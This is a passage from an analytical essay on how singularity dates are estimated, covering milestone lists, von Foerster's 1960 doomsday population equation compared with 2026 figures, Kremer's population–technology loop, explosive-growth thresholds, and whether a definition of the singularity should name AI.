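The two lists have no sources in common. Modis worked from Western publications in English. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western works and three were Western works in English. Korotayev relied on the dates in the Russian original of Panov's paper because Panov added some articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, for an English version. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match closely.

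This is good evidence that nobody copied anyone else's list, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration is real, because people can share a bias without sharing sources. Modis and Panov both looked back from about 2000 and used books by modern scholars. If such scholars tend to remember one milestone for each doubling of age, the two lists will have similar constants and similar singularity dates even if they contain entirely different events. Less overlap between the lists makes it harder to attribute their agreement to the events themselves.

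The lists also differ mostly before agriculture, where differences don't affect the singularity date. From agriculture onward, they match almost entry for entry, except that Panov has nothing for 1900. These recent entries determine the date, which helps explain why the two dates are only two years apart. Korotayev partly attributes their closeness to coincidence.

Modis, who raised the memory objection himself in 2012, answers it differently. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He argues that a handful of outstanding milestones should be remembered long afterward. In addition, the fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important.

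Modis is probably right that historians have not overlooked a milestone as important as the printing press. But the objection is also that recent events seem more important than they are. Future historians might treat the transistor, the Internet and AI as one milestone called computing, just as Modis treats the wheel, writing and bronze as one. The gap after 1900 would then be much longer, and the acceleration of the past century would largely disappear.

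A better test would set the rules before anyone chose the events. Compilers could agree on a definition of a milestone, apply it to one period at a time without knowing the spacing in the others, and use equally fine divisions for every period. Turchin's definition of a metasystem transition might work, if analysts could agree on how to count the transitions. Neither Modis nor Panov used such a rule.

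### How the date moves

Authors have reached different dates by changing the events, the method or the meaning of the date. Panov assumed that each phase of evolution was shorter than the previous one by a constant factor, which he estimated as 2.67, and calculated that the phases converged on 2004. Korotayev used the same events but fitted a curve to the rate at which they occurred, and got 2027.

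| Author | Data | Method | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Grinchenko | His own series of evolutionary stages | A calculation unlike Panov's or Korotayev's | 1981 | Evolution begins to slow |
| Panov | 20 phase transitions | Phases shrink by a factor of 2.67 | 2004 | The accelerating series reaches its limit |
| Modis (a trend he rejects) | 28 milestones | Gaps roughly halve | About 2021 | Runaway change |
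| Korotayev | Panov's list | Hyperbola fitted to the rates | 2027 | A slowdown replaces acceleration |
| Korotayev | Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it | Hyperbola fitted to the rates | 2029 | A slowdown replaces acceleration |
| Schmidhuber | Major events since 40,000 years ago | Gaps halve | About 2040 | History converges |
| Kurzweil | Growth in computing power | An exponential reaches a chosen threshold | 2045 | Human capability changes profoundly |

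Kurzweil's date differs in kind from the others because it depends on one technology, computing, whereas a list of milestones specifies none in advance. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity people produce each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. He judged that this change would be profound enough to count as the singularity, and that the changes of the early 2030s would not. A threshold of a million would have been just as legitimate and would have given an earlier year.

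Technology-neutral lists therefore give dates from 1981 to about 2040. Two of these dates, and the date implied by the trend that Modis rejected, have passed without anyone recording infinitely many milestones. This refutes any literal reading of the dates, but Grinchenko and Korotayev never expected the number of milestones to become infinite.

### Reading the date as the start of a slowdown

In *The Singularity in Big History*, an overview of a book they edited, Korotayev and LePoire report that the book's contributors interpret the long trend in three ways: some see a path to a technological singularity, some see part of an S-shaped curve with a limit, and some see no pattern. Korotayev and Modis both choose the S-shaped curve, but for different reasons.

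Korotayev bases his argument on world population, which followed a hyperbola with nearly the same singularity date until growth began to slow in the early 1970s, decades before that date. He thinks the evolution of society as a whole has followed the same course. He also cites studies, nearly all from before 2020, that found slower economic and technological growth in recent decades. David LePoire attributes a slowdown to costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend more on the environment.

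The milestones do not show this slowdown. The last gap in Panov's list, from 1950 to 1991, was 41 years, as Korotayev's curve predicts. If evolution had begun to slow in the 1970s, the gap should have been longer. The list's excellent fit to the curve therefore makes it hard for Korotayev to use the list as evidence of an early slowdown, and the case for one has to come from other data.

Modis starts from the rule that all natural growth eventually follows an S-shaped curve. To estimate how much growth remains, Modis looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. Each began to look explosive at between 3 and 28 per cent of its final ceiling, or of the ceiling Modis expected. Anything that looks explosive now should therefore grow less than a hundredfold more. The weakness of this argument is that Modis showed in the same review that no particular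 point on an exponential curve is explosive, because the apparent bend moves when someone rescales the chart.

Modis's latest list gives some support to the idea that acceleration is weakening. In the 2025 study, the gaps between milestones from the Renaissance to AI are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Milestones are still arriving faster, since each gap is shorter than the one before. But the first two reductions were each more than half, while the last two were only 20 and 36 per cent. Modis's curve projects a future slowdown, with the next gap about as long as the last and the following one 35 to 40 years.

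Two gaps are weak evidence for such a turning point, and one of them depends on dating AI to 2023. Before then, even less evidence distinguished a runaway from a slowdown. Modis found that an exponential and an S-shaped curve fit the older list about equally well, except at the most recent data point, the 45 years between 1950 and 1995.

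## Dates from population and economic growth

Population and economic output are also technology-neutral, and using them avoids having to choose milestones. Researchers estimate how many people were alive at each date, or how much they produced, and fit a curve to the estimates. The best-known date from this method was 13 November 2026, which has now passed, so we can compare the curve with what happened.

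### The doomsday equation

Crowding slows the growth of most species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for instance, multiply until they reach a ceiling. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that communication reverses this effect in people, because a larger population can form a stronger coalition, until humanity is almost a single player in a game against nature. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people.

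To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost an ordinary hyperbola, and the population doubles whenever about half the remaining time has passed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

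The choice of 13 November as the exact day was a joke. As the biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

### What happened instead

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population in 2026 would be about 8.3 billion and growing by a little over 0.8 per cent a year. The table compares the 1960 equation with UN estimates for earlier years.

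| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth per year on the curve | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% | 0.9% |

Authors disagree about when the equation stopped working. Korotayev puts the divergence in the early 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Both dates are defensible because the first refers to the population's growth rate and the second to its size. Actual growth fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s, but the population was already above the curve, which did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. The population was still ahead in 1987, when the cybernetician Umpleby published an article titled "World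 Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Someone who tracks only the size of a quantity may therefore notice 20 years late that it has stopped accelerating.

The equation is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If we make the singularity date later by the full five and a half years and keep the other constants the same, the curve still gives 33 billion people in November 2026.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. According to an analysis quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the recent decline in fertility to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child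 more expensive. The decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation but not of the article, in which von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Family size has since fallen to roughly that level without a central controller.

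### Whether the forecast failed

Korotayev argues that the forecast succeeded. He writes that von Foerster and colleagues never believed the population would become infinite, and that the forecast really meant a centuries-old pattern was about to end. The pattern began to end within a few years. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself.

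The article is less clear. Its subtitle supports Korotayev and Rocha, because it makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But the article also states with "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, and that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death".

Korotayev is right that the equation implies a deadline for the growth pattern to end, and we can put that deadline earlier than 2026. Hardly any country has ever grown by more than about 4 per cent a year through births alone. The curve reaches 4 per cent in 2002, so the pattern had to end by then. The equation could not be used to predict that it would end 30 years earlier, or that it would end through smaller families rather than famine. Any hyperbola fitted to a finite quantity implies such a deadline, so the end of the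 pattern is weak evidence that von Foerster and colleagues had understood its cause.

A hyperbola can also approximate some other law. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from an equation in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. The derivation keeps only the first part of that relationship, which is accurate while the feedback is weak but fails near the singularity. The full equation speeds up even more and would reach infinity sooner, so something outside it has to stop the growth.

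### How firm the date was

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This would be a good answer to Kelly's complaint that the singularity always seems near, because Charlemagne's predicted date would have been more than a thousand years away.

Newer estimates of past populations make the claim doubtful. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found several patterns in succession:

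- Until about 3000 BC, the population grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years.
- From then until about 1700, it grew faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have become infinite in the year 3130.
- From 1700 to 2000, it followed a much steeper curve with a singularity date of 2030.
- Since 2000, it has grown more slowly than that curve.

On these figures, Charlemagne would have been wrong about the date by more than a thousand years. The two studies disagree partly because they use different estimates for the distant past. The 1960 equation gives 95 million people in the year 1, while Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million. A population series doesn't require choosing which events to include, as Modis and Panov did with their milestones, but its early figures are estimates because nobody counted the world's people before modern times.

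Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose linearly with population. This does not prove that fossil fuels caused the growth, but it illustrates a risk of leaving technology out of a growth curve. The curve can still depend on a particular technology and change course when people adopt a different one.

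Even the modern data leave the date uncertain. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. All three gave reasonable fits, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Korotayev is impressed by how closely von Foerster's date of 2027 matches the dates from his own milestone fits, but the match is less remarkable when the acceptable dates span 20 years.

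Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. This forecast already looks doubtful. The UN's estimate for 2026 is slightly above the peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The formula also implies growth of about 0.4 per cent in 2026, half the UN's rate. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

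### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land support more people, and those people have still more ideas. Sandberg gives the equations, which lead to von Foerster's curve in four steps.

1. Output, Y, depends on technology, A, and population, L. Land is limited, so doubling the number of people less than doubles output: Y = c(AL)^(1 − α), where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1/3, twice as many people produce 59 per cent more.
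2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any surplus into more children. This requires the population to grow (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology, or twice as fast if α is 1/3.
3. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and new ideas build on old ones. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population, and equals BL, where B is a constant.
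4. Combining the last two steps, the growth rate of population is BL(1 − α)/α. Multiplying this rate by L gives the number of people added each year:

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] × L²

When the population doubles, the number of people added each year quadruples. This is Ord's growth equation with r equal to 2, so it has a singularity date.

Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to population through most of history, as the model requires. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that both rose for thousands of years will appear related. His comparison of separated regions is more persuasive. Rising seas after the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology and denser populations. But there are only a few such regions, and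 they also differed in crops and animals.

If technology eventually raises output per person too, output should accelerate even more than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a quadratic hyperbola, in which halving the time left until the singularity date quadruples output instead of doubling it.

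### How the loop broke

The second step of Kremer's model stopped being true in rich countries beginning in the nineteenth century, and later in most others. Incomes rose and birth rates fell as people used extra output to live better instead of raising more children.

In the model, if the population stops growing, BL is constant, so technology grows at a constant rate. Growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential, even if technology has no limit and people remain as inventive as before. The world economy has slowed somewhat more than that, from growth of over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent now. One reason may be that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that maintaining the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

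In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus reports research finding that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. This does not refute Kremer's model, which covers the whole world, because a country with few children can use ideas from everywhere else. According to Sandberg's summary, Heylighen thinks the loop between population and technology has changed but not broken. In his view, parents have fewer children but invest more in each, so technology now depends more on education and earlier technology than on the number of people.

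AI could restore the loop by replacing the missing step. Money used to buy food, which supported more people, some of whom had ideas. Today a company can spend more on research, but it cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do it. If AI systems can do research, money can buy computers that produce ideas, and those ideas can produce more money without population growth.

A model that Sandberg reviews makes the condition precise. New ideas appear at a speed proportional to

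Kᵝ × Lᵞ × Aᶿ

where K is the capital used in research, L the number of researchers and A the existing stock of knowledge. The exponents measure how much each contributes. If the number of researchers is fixed and people keep investing a share of output, capital eventually grows in step with knowledge. The speed of growth is then proportional to A raised to the power θ + β, and there is a singularity date if θ + β is greater than 1.

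Suppose θ is 0.3 because ideas are getting harder to find, and β is 0.2 because equipment is of limited use without researchers. The sum is 0.5, and growth slows. If machines can do nearly all the work and β rises to 0.9, the sum is 1.2, and growth becomes hyperbolic with the same number of people. Any capital that could replace researchers would satisfy the condition, not only AI, so this version of the argument is technology-neutral.

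The argument depends on β, and nobody can infer its future value from past growth. Machines may do most research tasks and still leave a few that only people can do, or experiments may take too long for extra computers to help. On this argument, the break in the 1970s doesn't settle the question, because it came from how people reproduce, and a manufactured research workforce would not have the same limit.

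### Singularities as ordinary changes of mode

Hanson's model, described earlier, uses three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a hyperbola. Sandberg points out that it is unusual in having several past singularities. These were the transitions to farming and to industry, and neither involved anything infinite. Each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

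Hanson estimated the date of the next singularity from the number of doublings per growth mode, which had been roughly constant, and concluded that another change might come sometime in the twenty-first century. On this view, a single smooth curve is unsuitable for dating it, because growth within a mode does not show when the mode will end. The estimate is rough because only two of the three modes have ended.

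The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. In the fitted model, this rate describes the industrial mode on its own. Actual growth should approach it as older modes of production lose importance, but has moved away from it since the 1960s. If we start from the present doubling time of about 23 years and apply Hanson's earlier speed-ups of 140 to 250 times, the next mode would double output every one to two months, rather than every week or two.

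Hanson's account and Kremer's differ most over the period since 1973. In Kremer's, the slowdown is the end of a million-year process, while in Hanson's it is an uneventful period within one growth mode. A sudden change to much faster growth would favour Hanson's account, but it would also fit Kremer's if AI had restored the loop, so growth figures alone could not show which is right.

### Tests for an approaching economic singularity

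The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, he asked whether rapid improvement in computing can spread to the rest of the economy. That depends on how easily people can substitute computing for other things.

Suppose computing accounts for 10 per cent of spending and improves by 30 per cent a year, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. The average improvement, weighted by spending, is 3.9 per cent a year. If people respond to cheaper computing by spending half their money on it, the average rises to 15.5 per cent. If they buy only a little more and its share falls to 2 per cent, the average falls to about 1.6 per cent, and the slow sectors limit overall growth. Similarly, in production, growth can take off only if capital replaces labour easily enough.

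Nordhaus proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching. Productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. In the American data, the two shares were rising, but most of the other measures were not moving as predicted. At their recent pace, the two shares would have taken about a century to reach the levels his model required. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but his data predate the present AI boom, so his tests are now more useful than his conclusion. Replacing information technology with whatever input is improving fastest would make the tests technology-neutral.

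David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. A plague or an invention changes the size of the economy, and the new size affects later growth, so a century of favorable shocks can bring the singularity forward. The model therefore produces a range of dates instead of one, and output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of its simulations.

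Recent growth had been slower than Roodman's model predicted, much as we would expect from Kremer's broken loop. Roodman did not take the infinity literally either. He read it as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and showed that adding natural resources to the model allows collapse as well as explosion.

Economists now often avoid the word "singularity" and ask about explosive growth instead. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two cases. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Neither can be observed directly, so Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report on AI and growth, used a threshold of 30 per cent annual growth in world output. The table compares this threshold with present growth, and its output figure is the International Monetary Fund's October 2025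 forecast.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 2026 | 0.8% | About 80 years |
| World output, 2026 forecast | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Hanson's industrial mode | 11.6% | 6.3 years |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Potapov's threshold, if applied to output | 300% | Half a year |

A growth threshold is easier to check than a singularity date, but it measures something different, because an economy that grew by 30 per cent a year forever would be growing exponentially and would have no singularity date. The threshold also has to apply to the whole world for a sustained period. Guyana's output, for example, grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 because the country had started to export oil.

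### Whether output can stand in for control

Potapov's definition concerns levels of control, and output would be a convenient substitute because governments already measure it. The two may rise together, since large-scale production needs specialists, who need someone or something to coordinate them. Von Foerster's coalition against nature is also close to Turchin's idea of separate systems coming under common control.

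Cities provide evidence for a link between output and organisation. Sandberg reviews work by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth and innovation rise more than proportionally with a city's population. If the scaling exponent is 1.15, a city with twice the population produces about 2.2 times as much. Since the number of people only doubled, the extra output must come from how they interact.

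Their model of urban growth contains a version of Potapov's shrinking waits. A city grows faster and faster until it runs short of some resource, then collapses unless an innovation removes the limit and starts a new cycle. Larger cities go through the cycle more quickly. With an exponent of 1.15, a cycle that starts at ten times the size lasts about 71 per cent as long. But an innovation such as a better water supply can remove a shortage without adding a level of control.

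Output can also change without any change in control. Oil raised Guyana's output more than it reorganised the country's society. And a new controller may add little to output or reduce it, as when a government rations food in wartime. GDP also omits unpaid work and undervalues free services, so software that coordinates millions of people may hardly affect it.

The years since 1973 are the hardest case for using output as a measure of control. Potapov treats the Internet as a new metasystem over computers, but it spread while world economic growth was slowing. Either the Internet added much less control than Potapov supposes, or it was a major transition that output did not reflect.

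Using output would also move the date of the singularity. Potapov's basic definition requires only that an accelerating pattern stop, and both population and output stopped accelerating in the early 1970s. By that definition, the singularity happened about 50 years ago, and people at the time mainly noticed that families were getting smaller and economic growth was slowing.

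## What is gained and lost by leaving machines out

A definition of the singularity that doesn't mention machines can place it in the early 1970s. Requiring a machine more intelligent than people would rule out that date, but it would also make the idea depend on one technology, which may not develop as its supporters expect.

### Definitions that name a machine

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. The date of the weak singularity depends on how people measure intelligence, and Kendiukhov offers the strong one as a remedy. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so people don't have to agree on which threshold to use.

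In the model, human engineers at first improve AI at a constant rate, so its intelligence grows exponentially. Once AI is as intelligent as the engineers, it takes over their work and growth becomes hyperbolic. Kendiukhov assumes, as an example, that AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months, like processor performance, and that people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines. The weak singularity then comes after about 10 years and the strong one about two years later. If people start out 1,000 times as intelligent, both come about five years later, but the gap between them stays the same.

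The remedy works only in theory, because Kendiukhov accepts that real AI cannot reach infinity. Anyone who wants to know whether a strong singularity has more or less happened must still choose a threshold. The model also depends on machines less than its title suggests. Its equations describe any designer that produces a better designer, so genetically enhanced researchers would follow the same curve if each generation sped up the next to the same degree.

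In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) make artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass human intelligence, a necessary condition of the singularity. They then try to measure how close it is by scoring nine abilities, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. Each ability starts at 50 per cent, and each relevant achievement raises the figure through Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They count seven achievements, including Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol. The nine scores average 83 per cent, which Lara and colleagues take as the probability that AGI will become a reality.

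Averaging these figures is a mistake, because if AGI needs all nine abilities, lacking even one would prevent it. Multiplying them, which would be correct if the abilities were independent, gives only about 14 per cent. The evidence is also out of date. Six of the seven achievements are in games and the seventh is a theorem prover from 1996, so the list includes no large language models.

Eden combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, conditions that enhanced people could meet as well as machines. This lets a critic say exactly which part is wrong. Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that the next step need not matter more than earlier increases in complexity.

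| What must happen | Needs a machine? | Needs acceleration? | Could enhanced people bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak singularity | Yes | No | No |
| Strong singularity | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI that can be copied and cannot stay secret | Yes | No | No |
| End of an accelerating series of control levels | No | Yes | Yes |

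### Several routes to the same event

Potapov's main argument for neutrality is that if the singularity requires AGI, every reason to doubt AGI is also a reason to doubt the singularity. *Technological Singularity* therefore separates the claim that new levels of control arrive ever faster from the claim that superhuman AI will probably produce the next one. Potapov believes both, but the second could be false without affecting the first. For instance, smarter people and faster computers might improve each other without any machine becoming generally intelligent.

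Braga and Logan (2019), who edited the journal issue containing Potapov's paper, drew the inference that the paper warns against. In *AI and the Singularity*, they equate the singularity with computers that exceed human intelligence, and they reject it because human intelligence also includes curiosity, intuition, values and humour. Their example is the first detection of gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. One detector registered the signal, but a glitch caused the software at another to miss it, and a scientist found it there by going through the data. Braga and Logan conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence.

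Potapov's first claim would still hold even if they were right about AI. Detectors, software and scientists together found something that the software alone had missed, and a neutral definition can include such combinations. Potapov responds similarly to the list of human qualities, arguing that progress without humour and emotional intelligence may be one-sided but can still accelerate.

Some invented probabilities show how much protection the extra routes provide. Suppose that, by some date, AI has a 50 per cent chance of producing the next transition, brain–computer interfaces have a 30 per cent chance and genetic engineering has a 20 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 per cent. Now suppose we lower AI's chance to 10 per cent because of a new argument. The chance of a singularity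 that requires AI falls from 50 to 10 per cent, while the chance of one that any of the three could cause falls only from 72 to about 50 per cent.

But the routes might share an obstacle. Suppose that all three need much cheaper computing, including genetic engineering, which relies on computers to analyse genomes. Let the chance of getting cheap computing be 60 per cent. To keep each route's overall chance the same as before, we assume that, once computing is cheap, AI succeeds five times out of six, interfaces half the time and genetic engineering a third of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

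0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/2 × 2/3) ≈ 0.57

The table also shows what happens if we become more pessimistic about AI alone, or about cheap computing.

| Assumption | AI | Interfaces | Genetic engineering | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 50% | 30% | 20% | 72% |
| Independent routes, new doubt about AI | 10% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Shared obstacle | 50% | 30% | 20% | 57% |
| Shared obstacle, new doubt about AI alone | 10% | 30% | 20% | 43% |
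| Shared obstacle, new doubt about cheap computing | 10% | 6% | 4% | 11% |

Including routes other than AI helps a great deal against doubts about AI alone, but is almost useless against doubts about something that every route needs.

The real routes to a singularity seem to have a lot in common. Vinge took confidence from the variety of routes, but acknowledged that three of his four depend on better computer hardware. In a passage that *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* reproduces, Bostrom argues that feeding more data into a brain would do little unless almost all of the brain could keep up, and that upgrading that much of it would amount to building AGI. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, even works on nanotechnology often treat advanced AI as a prerequisite for nanotechnology's full potential. Potapov argues that copying human minds into computers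 efficiently requires a detailed model of intelligence, and that anyone who had one could build an AI first.

Genetic enhancement probably depends least on AI, but it is so slow that it adds little to the chance of a transition within a few decades.

Neutrality therefore raises the probability, but by less than the number of routes suggests. In the example, it rises from 50 to 72 per cent because more events count as success under the broader claim, not because anyone has learned anything new about technology. The probability that AI will surpass people is still 50 per cent.

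### Past cases and obsolete hardware

If the singularity is defined by transitions, people can check whether the intervals between past transitions really shrank, even if they disagree about what to count as one. A definition that requires superhuman AI has no past cases to check. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity: A Nuanced and Contextual Approach to Potential Scenarios*, describes a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable and concedes that nobody can test the idea empirically yet.

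Neutral definitions also last longer. An observer of early life who measured advances in control by the complexity of genomes would have missed the importance of nervous systems, which control behaviour in a new way. Lara and colleagues' list of game-playing programs has a similar weakness after only seven years. But a test that names a machine may be more useful for a forecast about the next two or three years, because hardware changes less in that time and people can agree on the test more easily than on what counts as control.

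### Which system to watch

A neutral definition does little to help a regulator decide what to monitor. Potapov treats this as a separate question and compares technologies by how soon they will be available and how quickly they can improve themselves, so the answer can change without affecting the definition.

At present the answer is likely to be AI. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* cites Potapov's account of accelerating transitions but associates the singularity with AI far more strongly than with any other technology. It describes AI as the autonomous coordination and regulation of computerised processes, which is close to a description of control. People who start from Potapov's definition may therefore watch the same data centres as people who start from AI, but only the first group would have a reason to look elsewhere if AI stalled.

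### The missing mechanism

Losing the causal mechanism is a greater loss. Good's argument explains why machine intelligence might grow explosively, but a series of shrinking intervals provides no such explanation. Sandberg points out that historical data on the rate of change can hardly support or refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting a trend assumes that the process behind the singularity is already under way.

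Kendiukhov's model shows how misleading a trend can be. Growth is exactly exponential until AI matches its engineers, and the same growth rate could occur with any gap between people and machines. A historian with perfect data from the first ten years would see nothing unusual, although the curve would become infinite about two years later. Kendiukhov suggests that the real change might be gradual, in which case the data could give some warning.

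However, a definition can include a mechanism without naming a machine. Kremer's loop between population and technology is one example, and Heylighen's theory of social evolution offers another. In that theory, people who solve a problem leave traces in a shared medium, and these traces, such as a worn path or a published method, help others. If the medium improves, solutions spread faster and more people can work on improving it further.

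A definition that names AI can also lack a mechanism. Sandberg noted in 2010 that there were hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the hardest problem in the field. Lara and colleagues, for example, expect AGI to improve itself, but their metric does not include a rate of self-improvement. A definition that names no technology but includes a feedback loop is therefore more informative than one that only requires a very clever machine.

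### What happens to people

Potapov deliberately leaves people out of the definition, arguing that we cannot define the singularity relative to humans because humans keep changing as parts of a larger system. Potapov also leaves open whether the next metasystem will include humans or drop them as an inefficient way of doing the same work.

Leaving machines out of the definition puts opposite outcomes in the same category. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which many authors present as one of the greatest threats to human existence, from a singularity of enhanced people who have overcome disease and ageing. Both could involve the same number of new control levels, arriving at the same speed. Eden attributes much of the confusion in public debate to mixing up the two, and a definition that covers both does not reduce that confusion.

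Potapov's reason for the omission is weak. Most questions about human welfare do not depend on cases that may be unclear, such as whether somebody with extensive genetic changes is still human. Historians can compare life expectancy in 1800 and 2000 even though people lived very differently.

A better argument is that a definition need not include everything that matters about an event. We can define a war without specifying who wins. Similarly, we can establish that a transition has occurred and then ask how many people survived it, how they live and what they can still decide. We would use those answers, not the number of control levels, to judge whether to welcome the transition.

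Leaving people out also makes it easier to count events that nobody noticed at the time, such as the end of accelerating population growth. Defenders of neutral definitions cannot simply dismiss these cases, since one advantage of such definitions is that they can be applied to the past. They can add a minimum size, as Potapov does with the Essential Singularity, but then they have to justify the threshold.

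### Whether people have a choice

Potapov writes that evolution happens independently of our desires, and doubts that people could choose to stop it. Governments and companies can speed up or slow down particular technologies, but Potapov finds it hard to imagine that all countries would ban every technology that might lead to a singularity. Critics could call this technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, treats the singularity as a myth and criticises theories that give technology a cosmic role that people once gave to divine or natural forces.

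Sandberg rejects the general charge of determinism by comparing models of technology with models of population. Demographers do not follow every couple's decisions, yet nobody accuses them of biological determinism. Millions of decisions that no law dictates can produce a stable trend, and we can describe that trend with a simple model without denying that people make those decisions.

This comparison is a good defence of models, but it undermines Potapov's stronger claim. World population stopped growing hyperbolically without any worldwide ban, mainly because people chose to have smaller families. Potapov may be right that governments cannot stop technological evolution by decree, but a trend made up of human decisions can end when enough people decide differently.

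The fatalism does not come from neutrality or objectivity. A country's divorce rate is objective, yet it depends entirely on people's choices. Vinge's singularity requires superhuman intelligence, yet he was at least as fatalistic as Potapov and wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a country that forbade it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. But he also believed that people could influence the initial conditions, although, as with starting an avalanche, it may not be clear which push is the right one.

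Vinge's argument that the singularity is inevitable is based on competition, so evidence about competition could weaken it. If rival countries enforced a limit on some profitable technology for decades, we would have less reason to think the singularity inevitable, but we would not need to redefine it.

### Technology that maintains itself

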